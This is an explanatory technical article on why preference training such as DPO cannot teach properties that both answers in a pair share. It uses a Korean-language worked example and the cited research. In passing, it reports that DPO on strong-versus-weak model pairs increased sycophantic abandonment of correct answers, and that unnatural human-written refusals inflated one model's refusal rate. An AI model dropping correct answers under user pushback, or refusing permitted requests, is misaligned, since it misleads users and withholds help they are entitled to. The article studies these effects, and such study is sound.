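# What Preference Optimization Cannot Teach When Both Answers Share a Property

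## How training on pairs of answers works

A large language model produces text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, which gives it broad knowledge but does not reliably teach it to answer questions well. They then turn it into an assistant in a second phase, called post-training. This phase typically combines supervised fine-tuning on example answers, direct preference optimization on pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning, according to *WildTrace* (2026), a study of methods for detecting training data.

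Direct preference optimization and many forms of reinforcement learning train a model on comparisons between answers. A comparison gives the model information about how two answers differ. It is much less clear what the model can learn about a property the answers share, such as their language, their approximate length, or the willingness to help they show.

### Imitation

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given answers token by token. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$, the loss is

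$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights, and each term is the log-probability of the next token given the prompt and the tokens before it. Training lowers the loss by raising the probability of exactly this answer. Everything in the answer counts, including its facts, its language and its length.

SFT has no term that lowers the probability of any particular bad answer. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the better answers in HH-RLHF, a public set of human-labelled conversations from the AI company Anthropic. The probability of the worse answers rose along with that of the better ones, because the model had learned to produce both good and bad versions of that kind of dialogue.

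### Comparison

A preference pair supplies the missing contrast with two answers to one prompt and a label that marks one of them as better. The answer marked as better is called the chosen answer, and the other is called the rejected answer. Suppose a user asks, in Korean, when King Sejong published the Korean alphabet. Answer A says in three Korean sentences that the king completed the alphabet in 1443 and published it in 1446. Answer B gives the wrong year in one Korean sentence. A labeler prefers A, so A is the chosen answer.

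Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that judgments like this are often easier to collect than expert-written answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT project made the approach standard. For that project, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for SFT and then ranked between four and nine model outputs for each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The labels were noisy, since two contractors agreed on a comparison only about 73% of the time.

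The usual way to turn such labels into mathematics is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired contests. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of a labeler preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give an even chance, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Only the gap between the scores enters, which is why whatever adds equally to both of them drops out.

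One use of preference pairs is to train a reward model, a model that gives each answer a score. Writing $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one (the winner and the loser), the reward model minimizes $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs. Reinforcement learning follows: the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to maximize

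$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from the start of this stage, usually right after SFT. The KL term measures how far the trained model's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without this penalty, the model could drift into kinds of text that the reward model scores unreliably, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

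The other main use dispenses with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution, in which the best model multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales. Solving that relation for $r$ gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

so a language model already implies a score for every answer. The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is awkward to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone and vanishes when one score is subtracted from the other. Write $s(y)$ for the part that remains, the score that the model in training implies for an answer:

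$$s(y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula produces the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big).$$

The margin is $s(y_w)-s(y_l)$, the implied score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. At the first step the trained model and the reference model are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If $\beta=0.1$ and training has raised the log-probability of Answer A by 2 and lowered that of Answer B by 3, the margin is $0.1\times(2+3)=0.5$ and the loss has dropped to about 0.47.

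Each update pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, with a weight of $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly therefore get the largest updates. With a larger $\beta$, the model reaches a given margin with a smaller departure from the reference model.

DPO is still in ordinary use. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small model trained with DPO for 140 updates of 128 pairs each. Its developers used a common variant that divides each answer's log-ratio by the answer's length in tokens. They set $\beta$ to 5, which makes sense only with that division.

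Three relatives of these methods come up often enough to need a definition.

- ORPO, the method of Hong and colleagues, adds a weighted preference term to the SFT loss on the chosen answer. The term compares the odds, $P/(1-P)$, of the two answers, and the method needs no reference model.
- KTO does without pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, label single answers as desirable or undesirable and score each against a baseline for the model's outputs in general. Splitting pairs into single examples in this way matched or beat DPO on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters.
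- GRPO is a reinforcement learning method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of answers to one question (64 in that work), and each answer's signal is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, that signal is zero, as *RePO* (2025) notes.

### Where the pairs come from

What a pair can teach depends on how its two answers differ, which depends heavily on who or what wrote them. Answers are on-policy if the model being trained, or a recent checkpoint of it, wrote them, and off-policy otherwise. Developers often compromise by sampling a batch of on-policy answers before training starts and mixing it with existing off-policy data, a practice that *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes.

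The distinction matters because a model assigns higher probability to its own writing than to text written by others. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) confirmed this on 2,000 prompts for every starting model in its experiments. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), human-written refusals used as chosen answers were so improbable under the model that training toward them inflated its refusal rate and damaged other abilities. The developers replaced these with refusals that the model itself had written under a special instruction. *CroCo* (2026) reports that in multilingual training, a model trained with DPO on another model's answers gained at most 1.7 points over its baseline, much less than with on-policy pairs.

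The oldest source of pairs is human labeling of samples from one model or a few close relatives. These samples vary in wording, detail and occasional mistakes. Crude surface properties may differ little between the chosen and rejected answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that in HH-RLHF, length, refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt each had only a weak effect on its own. The samples also share whatever the model nearly always does. For example, more than 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English, so hardly any of its comparisons can have been between answers in different languages.

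Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how often sampled answers leave out preferences that people hold. In their example, a user writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one, but if the model samples only secular replies, no labeler can express the first preference. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found a wide spread of preferences between traditional and secular values. They then drew sets of four answers from each of 21 language models. On average, only 15% of the sets contained even one answer that leaned toward traditional values. DPO and GRPO failed to learn the missing preferences from data of this kind, and more labelers would not have helped. SFT failed too, since a model cannot imitate an answer that nobody sampled.

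A cheaper way to build pairs is to replace the person with a judge, either a reward model or another language model, that ranks several samples from one model. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) sampled five answers per prompt and kept the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote both answers, turning one into the other took 427 token edits on average, and their log-probabilities under that model differed by 32. When two different models wrote the answers, the figures were 542 and 226. Answers from a single model thus share much of their voice and habits, probably including their choice of language, and differ more in what the judge scores. However, length and formatting often sway the judge, and picking the extremes of its ranking can build those preferences into the pairs.

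In the third source, a strong model writes every chosen answer and a weak model writes every rejected one, so individual answers don't need to be judged. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model, describes pairs in which Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B, about a fiftieth of the size, wrote the rejected ones. These made up 125,000 of the pairs for its 7-billion-parameter version. Another 125,000 came from a pool of 23 models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, according to Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*.

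Pairs of this third kind vary in quality, but also in every habit that separates the two writers. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, put a number on it. If the strong model shows some trait in a fraction $p_c$ of its answers and the weak model in a fraction $p_r$, a guesser who sees nothing except that trait can identify the chosen answer with accuracy

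$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

If one model used bullet points in 70% of its answers and the other in 30%, someone guessing which model wrote which answer in a pair from the bullet points alone would be right 70% of the time. If the strong model answered Korean prompts in Korean 99% of the time and the weak one 97%, someone guessing from the language alone would be right 51% of the time, barely better than chance.

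Length usually falls on the same side of that contrast as bullet points. Curci and colleagues found that the chosen answer was longer in 81% to 87% of pairs from Qwen and Gemma models, compared with 55% in a dataset with many writers and a judge. The pattern does not hold for all strong models. In pairs from the OLMo 2 family, the chosen answer was longer slightly less than half the time, though formatting still revealed which model wrote it. The Olmo 3 developers also saw a bias toward longer chosen answers, and they capped the difference in length at 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn parts of their data.

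A property can look shared to someone reading the pairs and still differ systematically across the dataset. Blank and colleagues studied how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. In Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO, although the pairs contained no overt examples of the behavior. Training only on the pairs of answers from a strong and a weak Qwen model gave a rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels in those pairs gave 0.6%. The strong Qwen model abandons correct answers far more often than the weak one, and training passed on that tendency through text that looked neutral.

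### What the Korean pair can teach

A pair can be described by its feature difference, which is the measured properties of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) uses the notation $\Delta\phi$ for this difference. The two answers to the question about King Sejong differ in accuracy by one correct date and in length by two sentences, but they contain the same amount of Korean.

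Answer A is both more accurate and longer, so the pair favors both properties equally. A model that has learned to get dates right and a model that has learned to write more would both rank Answer A first, so this label does not show which one the model has learned. Pairs in which a short correct answer beat a long wrong one would show the difference, but they are scarce in a dataset where the chosen answer is longer four times out of five. Length then becomes a spurious property, which means it predicts the label but isn't what the trainer wants to reward.

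Both answers are in Korean, so the labeler had no English answer to reject and the pair doesn't compare languages. If both answers were translated into English and the prompt stayed in Korean, the feature difference would be the same, even though the user would now get a reply in the wrong language. SFT on Answer A alone would behave quite differently, because every token the model is trained to imitate is part of a Korean sentence.

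Researchers disagree about how much this matters. One view is that the model learns from the difference between the answers, so two mediocre answers can improve it if one is reliably better. Another is that comparison will not teach the qualities both answers share, so those need a different training signal, such as imitation of good answers. A third view is that preference training changes shared properties anyway, because the loss constrains only the margin between the answers. The probabilities of both answers can therefore rise or fall together while the margin grows, as Yuan, Zeng and colleagues observed in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024).

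## Why a property shared by both answers drops out of the loss

People who hold any of these three views can accept the same algebra. They disagree about how much of it applies to a real language model. The algebra holds exactly for a simplified model in which each property of an answer has its own adjustable weight, so that model is the place to start.

### The gradient of a simple model

A log-linear policy describes each answer by a list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$, such as its accuracy, its length and the amount of Korean in it. It gives the answer the probability

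$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\theta^\top\phi(x,y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(\theta^\top\phi(x,y'))}.$$

Here $\theta$ holds one weight per property, and $\theta^\top\phi$ multiplies each property by its weight and adds up the results. A positive weight on length makes longer answers more likely. Differentiating the log-probability with respect to the weights gives

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\phi(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}[\phi(x,y')].$$

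The last term is the average of each property over the model's own answers to the prompt. SFT moves the weights in the direction given by the full expression. If the model currently answers the King Sejong question in Korean 90% of the time, imitating a Korean answer gives the Korean weight a push of $1-0.9=0.1$. The push shrinks to zero only as the share of Korean answers approaches 100%.

DPO subtracts one such gradient from another. The average depends on the prompt and the model, so it is the same for both answers, and it cancels:

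$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)=\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l)=\Delta\phi.$$

Write $\tilde\theta=\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the change in the weights since the start of training. The margin is then $\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi$, and Moya and colleagues give the gradient of the loss for one pair as

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\big[1-\sigma(\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi)\big]\,\Delta\phi.$$

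The bracket is the weight $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ again. It changes only the size of the update, which always points in the direction of $\Delta\phi$. For the Korean pair, the language entry of $\Delta\phi$ is $1-1=0$, so the language weight gets no update at any step, however many pairs of the same kind we add.

The loss subtracts within each pair before it averages over pairs, so a shared property drops out even if it varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose half of a dataset consists of Korean prompts with two Korean answers each, and the other half of English prompts with two English answers each. If Korean answers are coded as 1 and English answers as 0, the differences are $1-1$ and $0-0$, which are both zero. The shared language therefore contributes nothing to the loss, even though every answer is in the user's language. SFT on the chosen answers alone would push the model toward replying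 in the user's language.

A model's behavior can change along a property even when training leaves the weight on that property unchanged. Suppose the reference model answers a Korean prompt with a short Korean text 60% of the time, a long Korean text 20%, a short English text 5% and a long English text 15%. If training multiplies the odds of a long text over a short one by 2.24 and doesn't change the language weight, the share of Korean falls from 80% to 73%, because this model's long answers are more often in English than its short ones. Between two texts of equal length, the odds of Korean against English stay the same.

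### Ten pairs, worked through

The table describes ten pairs. An entry is +1 if the chosen answer has more of the property, −1 if the rejected answer has more, and 0 if both have it equally.

| Number of pairs | Accuracy | Length | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

In six of these pairs, one answer is both more accurate and longer, and the labeler chose it five times. In the other four, the more accurate answer is the shorter one, and the labeler chose it twice. Let $a$ and $b$ stand for $\beta$ times the change in the accuracy weight and the length weight. The loss is lowest when the model reproduces both frequencies:

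$$\sigma(a+b)=\tfrac56,\qquad \sigma(a-b)=\tfrac24.$$

The equation on the right gives $a=b$, and the one on the left gives $a+b=\ln 5$, so each is $\tfrac12\ln 5\approx0.80$. Both weights therefore rise by about $0.80/\beta$, and the average loss falls from 0.69 to 0.55.

The language weight appears in neither equation, so setting it to 0, 50 or −50 leaves all ten margins the same. The loss stays at 0.55 even though, at −50, the model would answer almost everything in English.

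These labels don't favor accuracy over length either. Four pairs offered a choice between the two, and the labels split evenly, whereas no pair offered a choice between Korean and English.

Moya and colleagues reach a formula for the general case by replacing the S-shaped curve in the gradient with a straight line, $1-\sigma(z)\approx\tfrac12-\tfrac z4$. Let $\mu$ be the average of $\Delta\phi$ over all pairs and $\Sigma$ the average of $\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$, a table of how much each property differs within pairs and how those differences go together. The average gradient becomes

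$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu+\frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\tilde\theta,$$

and training comes to rest where it is zero, at

$$\Sigma\tilde\theta=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu.$$

In the example,

$$\mu=\begin{pmatrix}0.4\\0.4\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.2&0\\0.2&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top two rows give accuracy and length each a weight of $0.8/1.2\approx0.67$, divided by $\beta$. This is below the exact 0.80 because the straight line fits well only for small margins. Its error stays below 0.02 for margins up to 1 but approaches 0.12 at 2, and the largest margin here is about 1.6. The bottom row reduces to $0=0$, so any language weight satisfies it. Moya and colleagues' theorems require $\Sigma$ to have an inverse, which it lacks when a property never differs within a pair. To apply the theorems to these ten pairs, one must first remove language from the list of properties.

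### How a spurious property picks up weight

Moya and colleagues divide properties into causal ones, which determine how good an answer is, and spurious ones. Take accuracy as causal and length as spurious. If each of them differs by one unit in every pair, and $\rho$ is the average product of the two differences, the equilibrium weight on length is

$$\tilde\theta_{\text{length}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_{\text{length}}-\rho\,\mu_{\text{accuracy}}}{1-\rho^2}.$$

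Moya and colleagues call the part with $\mu_{\text{length}}$ mean bias. Chosen answers are longer on average, so the first update raises the length weight. The part with $\rho$ is correlation leakage. Differences in length correlate with differences in accuracy, so the fit can attribute the effect of one property to the other. In the ten pairs, mean bias adds $0.83/\beta$ and leakage subtracts $0.17/\beta$.

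Because the two parts can offset each other, how often the longer answer wins is a poor guide to what training will do. If the counts in the table were 4, 3, 1 and 2, the longer answer would win exactly half the time and the average difference in length would be zero, but the length weight would still fall, by $0.17/\beta$ in the linearized solution and $0.20/\beta$ in the exact one. This is because the more accurate answer would win three times out of four when it is shorter but only four times out of six when it is longer, so the best fit would include a mild preference for shorter answers.

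In another set of twelve pairs, the winning answer is longer and more accurate in six, shorter and more accurate in three, longer and less accurate in one, and shorter and less accurate in two. The longer answer wins seven of the twelve, but the length weight stays at zero. The more accurate answer wins three times out of four whether it is longer or shorter, so length adds nothing once the model takes accuracy into account.

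The twelve-pair case helps in interpreting the main theorem of Moya and colleagues, which states that mean bias or correlation "generically" produces a nonzero spurious weight, meaning except when the effects cancel exactly. They cancel in the ideal case for preference learning, where labelers judge by accuracy alone, their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and the model has a perfect measure of accuracy. Real data don't meet these conditions, so length will usually get some weight. The amount depends on what accuracy leaves unexplained in the labels, and the theorem does not quantify it.

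More data from the same source would not help, because $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ describe the source and don't depend on sample size. Moya and colleagues split a deployed model's error into estimation error, which shrinks with more data, and error from changed circumstances, which does not. They tested this on choices between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while five irrelevant attributes, such as lobby size and building age, were only correlated with quality in the training pairs. A language model trained with standard DPO picked the better hotel 92% of the time on new pairs of the same kind. Its accuracy dropped to 74% when the researchers removed the correlation and to 64% when they reversed it.

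### Constant, uninformative and predictive properties

A property can do one of three things in a preference dataset, and language serves to illustrate all of them.

If both answers in every pair are in the same language, the loss does not depend on the language weight. Training on these pairs therefore won't move the weight, or move it back if something else changes it.

Suppose instead that a developer adds pairs with the same content in Korean and in English, and that each language wins half of them. Language now varies without predicting the label. Averaged over the two possible winners, the loss on such a pair is

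$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big],$$

where $m$ is the margin between the Korean and the English version. This is 0.69 at $m=0$, 0.81 at $m=1$ and 1.13 at $m=2$. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, derive the gradient, which is $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\tanh(m/2)$ times the difference between the two answers. It is zero when the margin is zero and otherwise pushes the margin back toward zero, which is why developers can add such ties on purpose to hold down a spurious property. But the margin measures change since the reference model, so these pairs preserve whatever habit that model had. If it answered a tenth of Korean prompts in English, they would tend to keep the share there.

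If language does predict the label, the model learns to favor the language that is preferred more often. If the Korean answer is preferred in nine of ten such pairs, the language weight rises by $\ln 9/\beta$, or about $2.2/\beta$. The weight falls by the same amount if the English answer is preferred in nine of ten, perhaps because the writer of the answers wrote better in English than in Korean. These changes happen whether or not the trainer intended them, because the loss has no term for the trainer's intent.

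For the log-linear policy, the constant case and the uninformative case have the same result, because only the language entry of $\Delta\phi$ can change the language weight. In a neural network, the results can differ.

### What stays exact in a neural network

No single weight in a neural network belongs to language, so much of the derivation becomes approximate. Two cancellations survive in full.

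As in the SFT loss, the log-probability of an answer is a sum with one term per token. If both answers begin with the same $k$ tokens, their first $k$ terms are identical and cancel in the margin, as do their gradients, whatever the design of the network. Suppose both answers about King Sejong open with his name in Korean script. The choice of Korean is then made within the shared opening, so the pair contains no direct signal about it. Words that both answers contain after they diverge do not cancel in this way, because different text precedes them.

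In the length-normalized variant of DPO, the shared terms don't cancel. If Answer A has 60 tokens and Answer B has 20, each term of the shared opening enters the margin with a coefficient of $\tfrac1{60}-\tfrac1{20}=-\tfrac1{30}$. Training then slightly lowers the probability of the opening, as it does whenever the chosen answer is longer.

The other term that cancels exactly is any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by some function $f(x)$ of the prompt produce the same preferences and the same best policy under the KL penalty. Losing this term is harmless because it changes the reward of every answer to the prompt by the same amount. The term cancels only when answers are compared. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) points out that a method that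 learns from single scored answers keeps the prompt-only term and has to estimate it.

Unlike a prompt-only term, the language of the Korean pair can vary with the answer, since an English answer to the same prompt is possible even though no pair contains one. Adding one point of reward to every Korean answer leaves the predicted label for every training pair unchanged, but it changes the best policy. That policy weights each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, so at $\beta=0.1$ the extra point multiplies the odds of Korean over English by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Preferences between Korean answers are consistent with both the original policy and the changed one.

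When two Korean answers use different words, their gradients only partly cancel. Raising the probability of one Korean sentence tends to make Korean more likely overall, and lowering the probability of another tends to make it less likely. How closely the two effects balance depends on which tokens the answers contain, how many there are, and how probable Korean already was at each step. The same parameters also produce the shared opening, so an update meant to change a date in the third sentence can also change the probability of the first word. Yuan and colleagues study this coupling, which they call gradient entanglement. If a property never differs within a pair, the loss cannot directly correct such side effects on it.

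### The same limit in models of human choice

Economists worked with this restriction long before DPO. Daniel McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972) models how people choose among options such as bus and train. In a conditional logit, each option has a list of attributes $z$ and a value $z^\top\gamma$, and the probability of choosing it is proportional to $e^{z^\top\gamma}$. Rodríguez's *The Conditional Logit Model* explains that with two options, the model reduces to ordinary logistic regression on the differences between their attributes. DPO with a log-linear policy has the same form, with $\Delta\phi$ in place of the difference in attributes and $\beta\tilde\theta$ in place of $\gamma$.

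Suppose a transport planner wants to know how much commuters care about fares, and in every city the bus and the train cost the same. Even if fares are twice as high in one city as in another, the difference between bus and train is zero for each commuter, so the planner cannot estimate the coefficient on fares from these choices. In this analogy, cities correspond to prompts.

In *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976), a survey of the field, McFadden describes people choosing between a bicycle and a pony. Their taste for animals or machines mostly determines which they pick. When they choose between two bicycles of different colors, those tastes largely cancel out and minor influences determine the choice. A researcher who offered people only pairs of bicycles would learn something about their color preferences but nothing about how much they like ponies.

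Discrete choice models also show how a property shared by every option can still matter. A commuter's income is the same whether they take the bus or the train, so it cannot enter the model on its own. Columbia Public Health's *Discrete Choice Model and Analysis* explains that an option's utility has meaning only in comparison with the options the person did not choose. Income can still enter in combination with an attribute that differs between the options, for instance if people with lower incomes care more about cost.

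Language can work in the same way. "Amount of Korean" doesn't differ between Answer A and Answer B, but "length, if the answer is in Korean" does. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, make the same point about prompts in general. If the type of task only adds the same amount to both answers' rewards, it drops out of the loss. They argue that this is rarely the case, because a summary should be more concise than a piece of creative writing, so the task changes how much a difference in length matters. Similarly, a model can learn from all-Korean pairs what makes one Korean answer better than another, but not when to write in Korean.

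### What a missing comparison costs

An undetermined weight does harm only if the trained model has to choose between answers that differ in that property. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, make this precise for reward models. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and they show that the error in the estimated weights shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$ after $n$ comparisons. However, they measure the error as

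$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_{\Sigma}=\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta^\star)^\top\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta^\star)},$$

where $\hat\theta$ holds the estimated weights, $\theta^\star$ the true ones, and $\Sigma$ is the same table of differences as before. In the ten-pair example, an error of 50 in the language weight adds nothing to this quantity. The estimate can converge by this measure and still be wildly wrong about language.

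Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two actions whose features are $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. If the first number means "in Korean" and the second means "accurate", both answers are in Korean but only one is accurate. Comparing them provides information only about accuracy, which is enough to choose between them. But if the model can also write an accurate English answer, $(0,1)$, the data give no basis for ranking it against the accurate Korean one.

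Their guarantee for the trained policy therefore includes a factor for coverage,

$$\big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(x,\pi^\star(x))-v]\big\|,$$

in which $\pi^\star$ is the best policy, $v$ is a comparison point that the analyst may choose freely, and $\lambda$ is a small positive constant. Let $v$ be the inaccurate Korean answer. If the best answer is in Korean, the difference lies entirely in accuracy and the factor is at most 1. If the best answer is in English, the factor grows as $1/\sqrt\lambda$, which is about 100 for $\lambda=0.0001$, and the guarantee becomes worthless.

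Even with good coverage of the best policy, the guarantee applies only to a pessimistic learner, which marks down answers unlike those in the data. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four actions in which a learner that picks whichever action its fitted reward model scores highest falls at least 0.1 short in expected reward, however much data it has. The pessimistic learner's shortfall in the same case shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. They regard the usual penalty for departing from the reference model as a practical stand-in for pessimism. On that reading, a developer can safely use pairs whose answers share a language if the reference model already answers in the right language and training keeps the model close to it. If the reference model often answers in the wrong language, staying close to it preserves the fault.

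Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use causal inference to derive a stricter condition. They treat the prompt and its two answers as a treatment that a labeler receives and the label as the outcome. Predicting labels for new texts then requires what they call latent positivity, where every combination of prompt and answer features has some chance of appearing in the data. A dataset in which the two answers are always in the same language fails this condition, because a Korean prompt with one Korean and one English answer has no chance of appearing in it.

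The linear model of Zhu and colleagues requires much less. A moderate number of pairs that differ in language would be enough to estimate a single language weight. But the model assumes that language adds the same amount to the reward whatever else the answer contains. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that their own conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, so the requirements for a real model probably fall between the two.

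They also measured what happens when coverage is thin. Using UltraFeedback, a public set of scored answers, they defined the true reward as one quarter of an answer's truthfulness rating plus three quarters of its instruction-following rating. They then trained reward models on datasets in which the two ratings were correlated to different degrees. With no correlation, accuracy was 69.3% on new pairs of the same kind and 64.5% on pairs where the ratings tended to go in opposite directions. With a correlation of 0.9, the figures were 67.6% and 57.8%. An ordinary test on held-out data would have shown only the smaller drop, from 69.3% to 67.6%. The correlation between the two ratings across UltraFeedback is 0.63.

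Pairs that separated the two ratings were rare in that experiment but did exist, so in principle enough data would have closed the gap. Another experiment removed the informative cases altogether. In an extended version of HH-RLHF, labelers who judged helpfulness saw only one type of prompt, and labelers who judged harmlessness saw only another. The reward models then had to predict each group's judgments on the other group's prompts. All three models scored just under 55%, where guessing would give 50%, even though two had architectures meant to separate the labeler's objective from the text. Accuracy improved for all three when the training data included some of the missing combinations.

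## The view that the difference between the answers does the teaching

Mistakes that both answers share cancel out of the loss, just as a shared language does. Suppose both answers about King Sejong misspell his name in the same way. SFT on Answer A would teach the misspelling, but DPO on the pair would hardly reinforce it. On this view, the answers in a pair don't need to be good, as long as the chosen one is better in the respect that matters. When a model fails to learn something from its preference data, the developer should therefore check whether the paired answers differ in that respect.

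### Weak answers that improve a stronger model

The main evidence comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). They propose that training on preference pairs can improve a model even if the chosen answers are no better than what it already writes, and that the model can end up writing better answers than the chosen ones. They call the difference in quality within a pair the "delta".

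Their simplest experiment measured one property, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, originally averaged 5.9 headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as one would expect from imitation. DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. When the answer with two headings was preferred instead, the average fell to 1.1. When both answers had three headings, the average after DPO was 6.1, close to the original 5.9.

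That last figure is a direct test of the algebra in a real language model. The model didn't move much, and it didn't move toward three headings. The figure of 81.1 shows a weakness of learning from differences, which give a direction but no stopping point. If the chosen answer has more headings in every pair, increasing the weight on headings always lowers the loss further.

The same pattern appears in general ability, though the gains are much smaller. The table gives average benchmark scores before training, after SFT on the chosen answers alone, and after DPO on the pairs. The first three rows are from Geng and colleagues, and the last is from *Olmo 3*.

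| Model in training | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Before | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weaker models | Worse answers | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Weaker models | Worse answers | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Its own | Llama-3.2-3B | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B, reasoning version | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

For the first two rows, the researchers removed from UltraFeedback all answers by models that ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B in a public comparison. In the third row, the model wrote all the chosen answers itself, so it was never trained on one better than its own. Swapping the labels in that experiment lowered the score to 63.2, so the gain, though only a small 0.4 points, did not come from preference training as such.

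Geng and colleagues found a larger gain in a larger test. They started from Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe whose preference data came from strong models, with GPT-4o as the judge at a cost of about $10,000. They kept its prompts and its starting model, which averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks, but replaced the answers. Qwen 2.5 3B, which scored 57.5, generated the chosen answers, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B generated the rejected ones. Training on these pairs raised the average to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 data. Even pairs from the 1.5B and 0.5B models raised it to 59.3, although the better of those two models scored only 45.8.

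### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues explain this with a model simple enough to solve. A student learns to answer yes-or-no questions, coded as 1 and 0, from two teachers. For a question with features $x$, the stronger teacher gives the label $y_c$ and the weaker one $y_r$. The student raises the log-probability of the first and lowers that of the second, so each update is proportional to

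$$(y_c-y_r)\,x.$$

If the teachers agree, the update is zero, whether they are both right or both wrong. If they disagree, exactly one is right, more often the stronger one. When the teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time and err independently, only the stronger is right on 28% of questions and only the weaker on 18%, so the student gets a correct signal from 61% of their disagreements. A student who is already right 80% of the time can learn from that signal, but would get worse by imitating either teacher.

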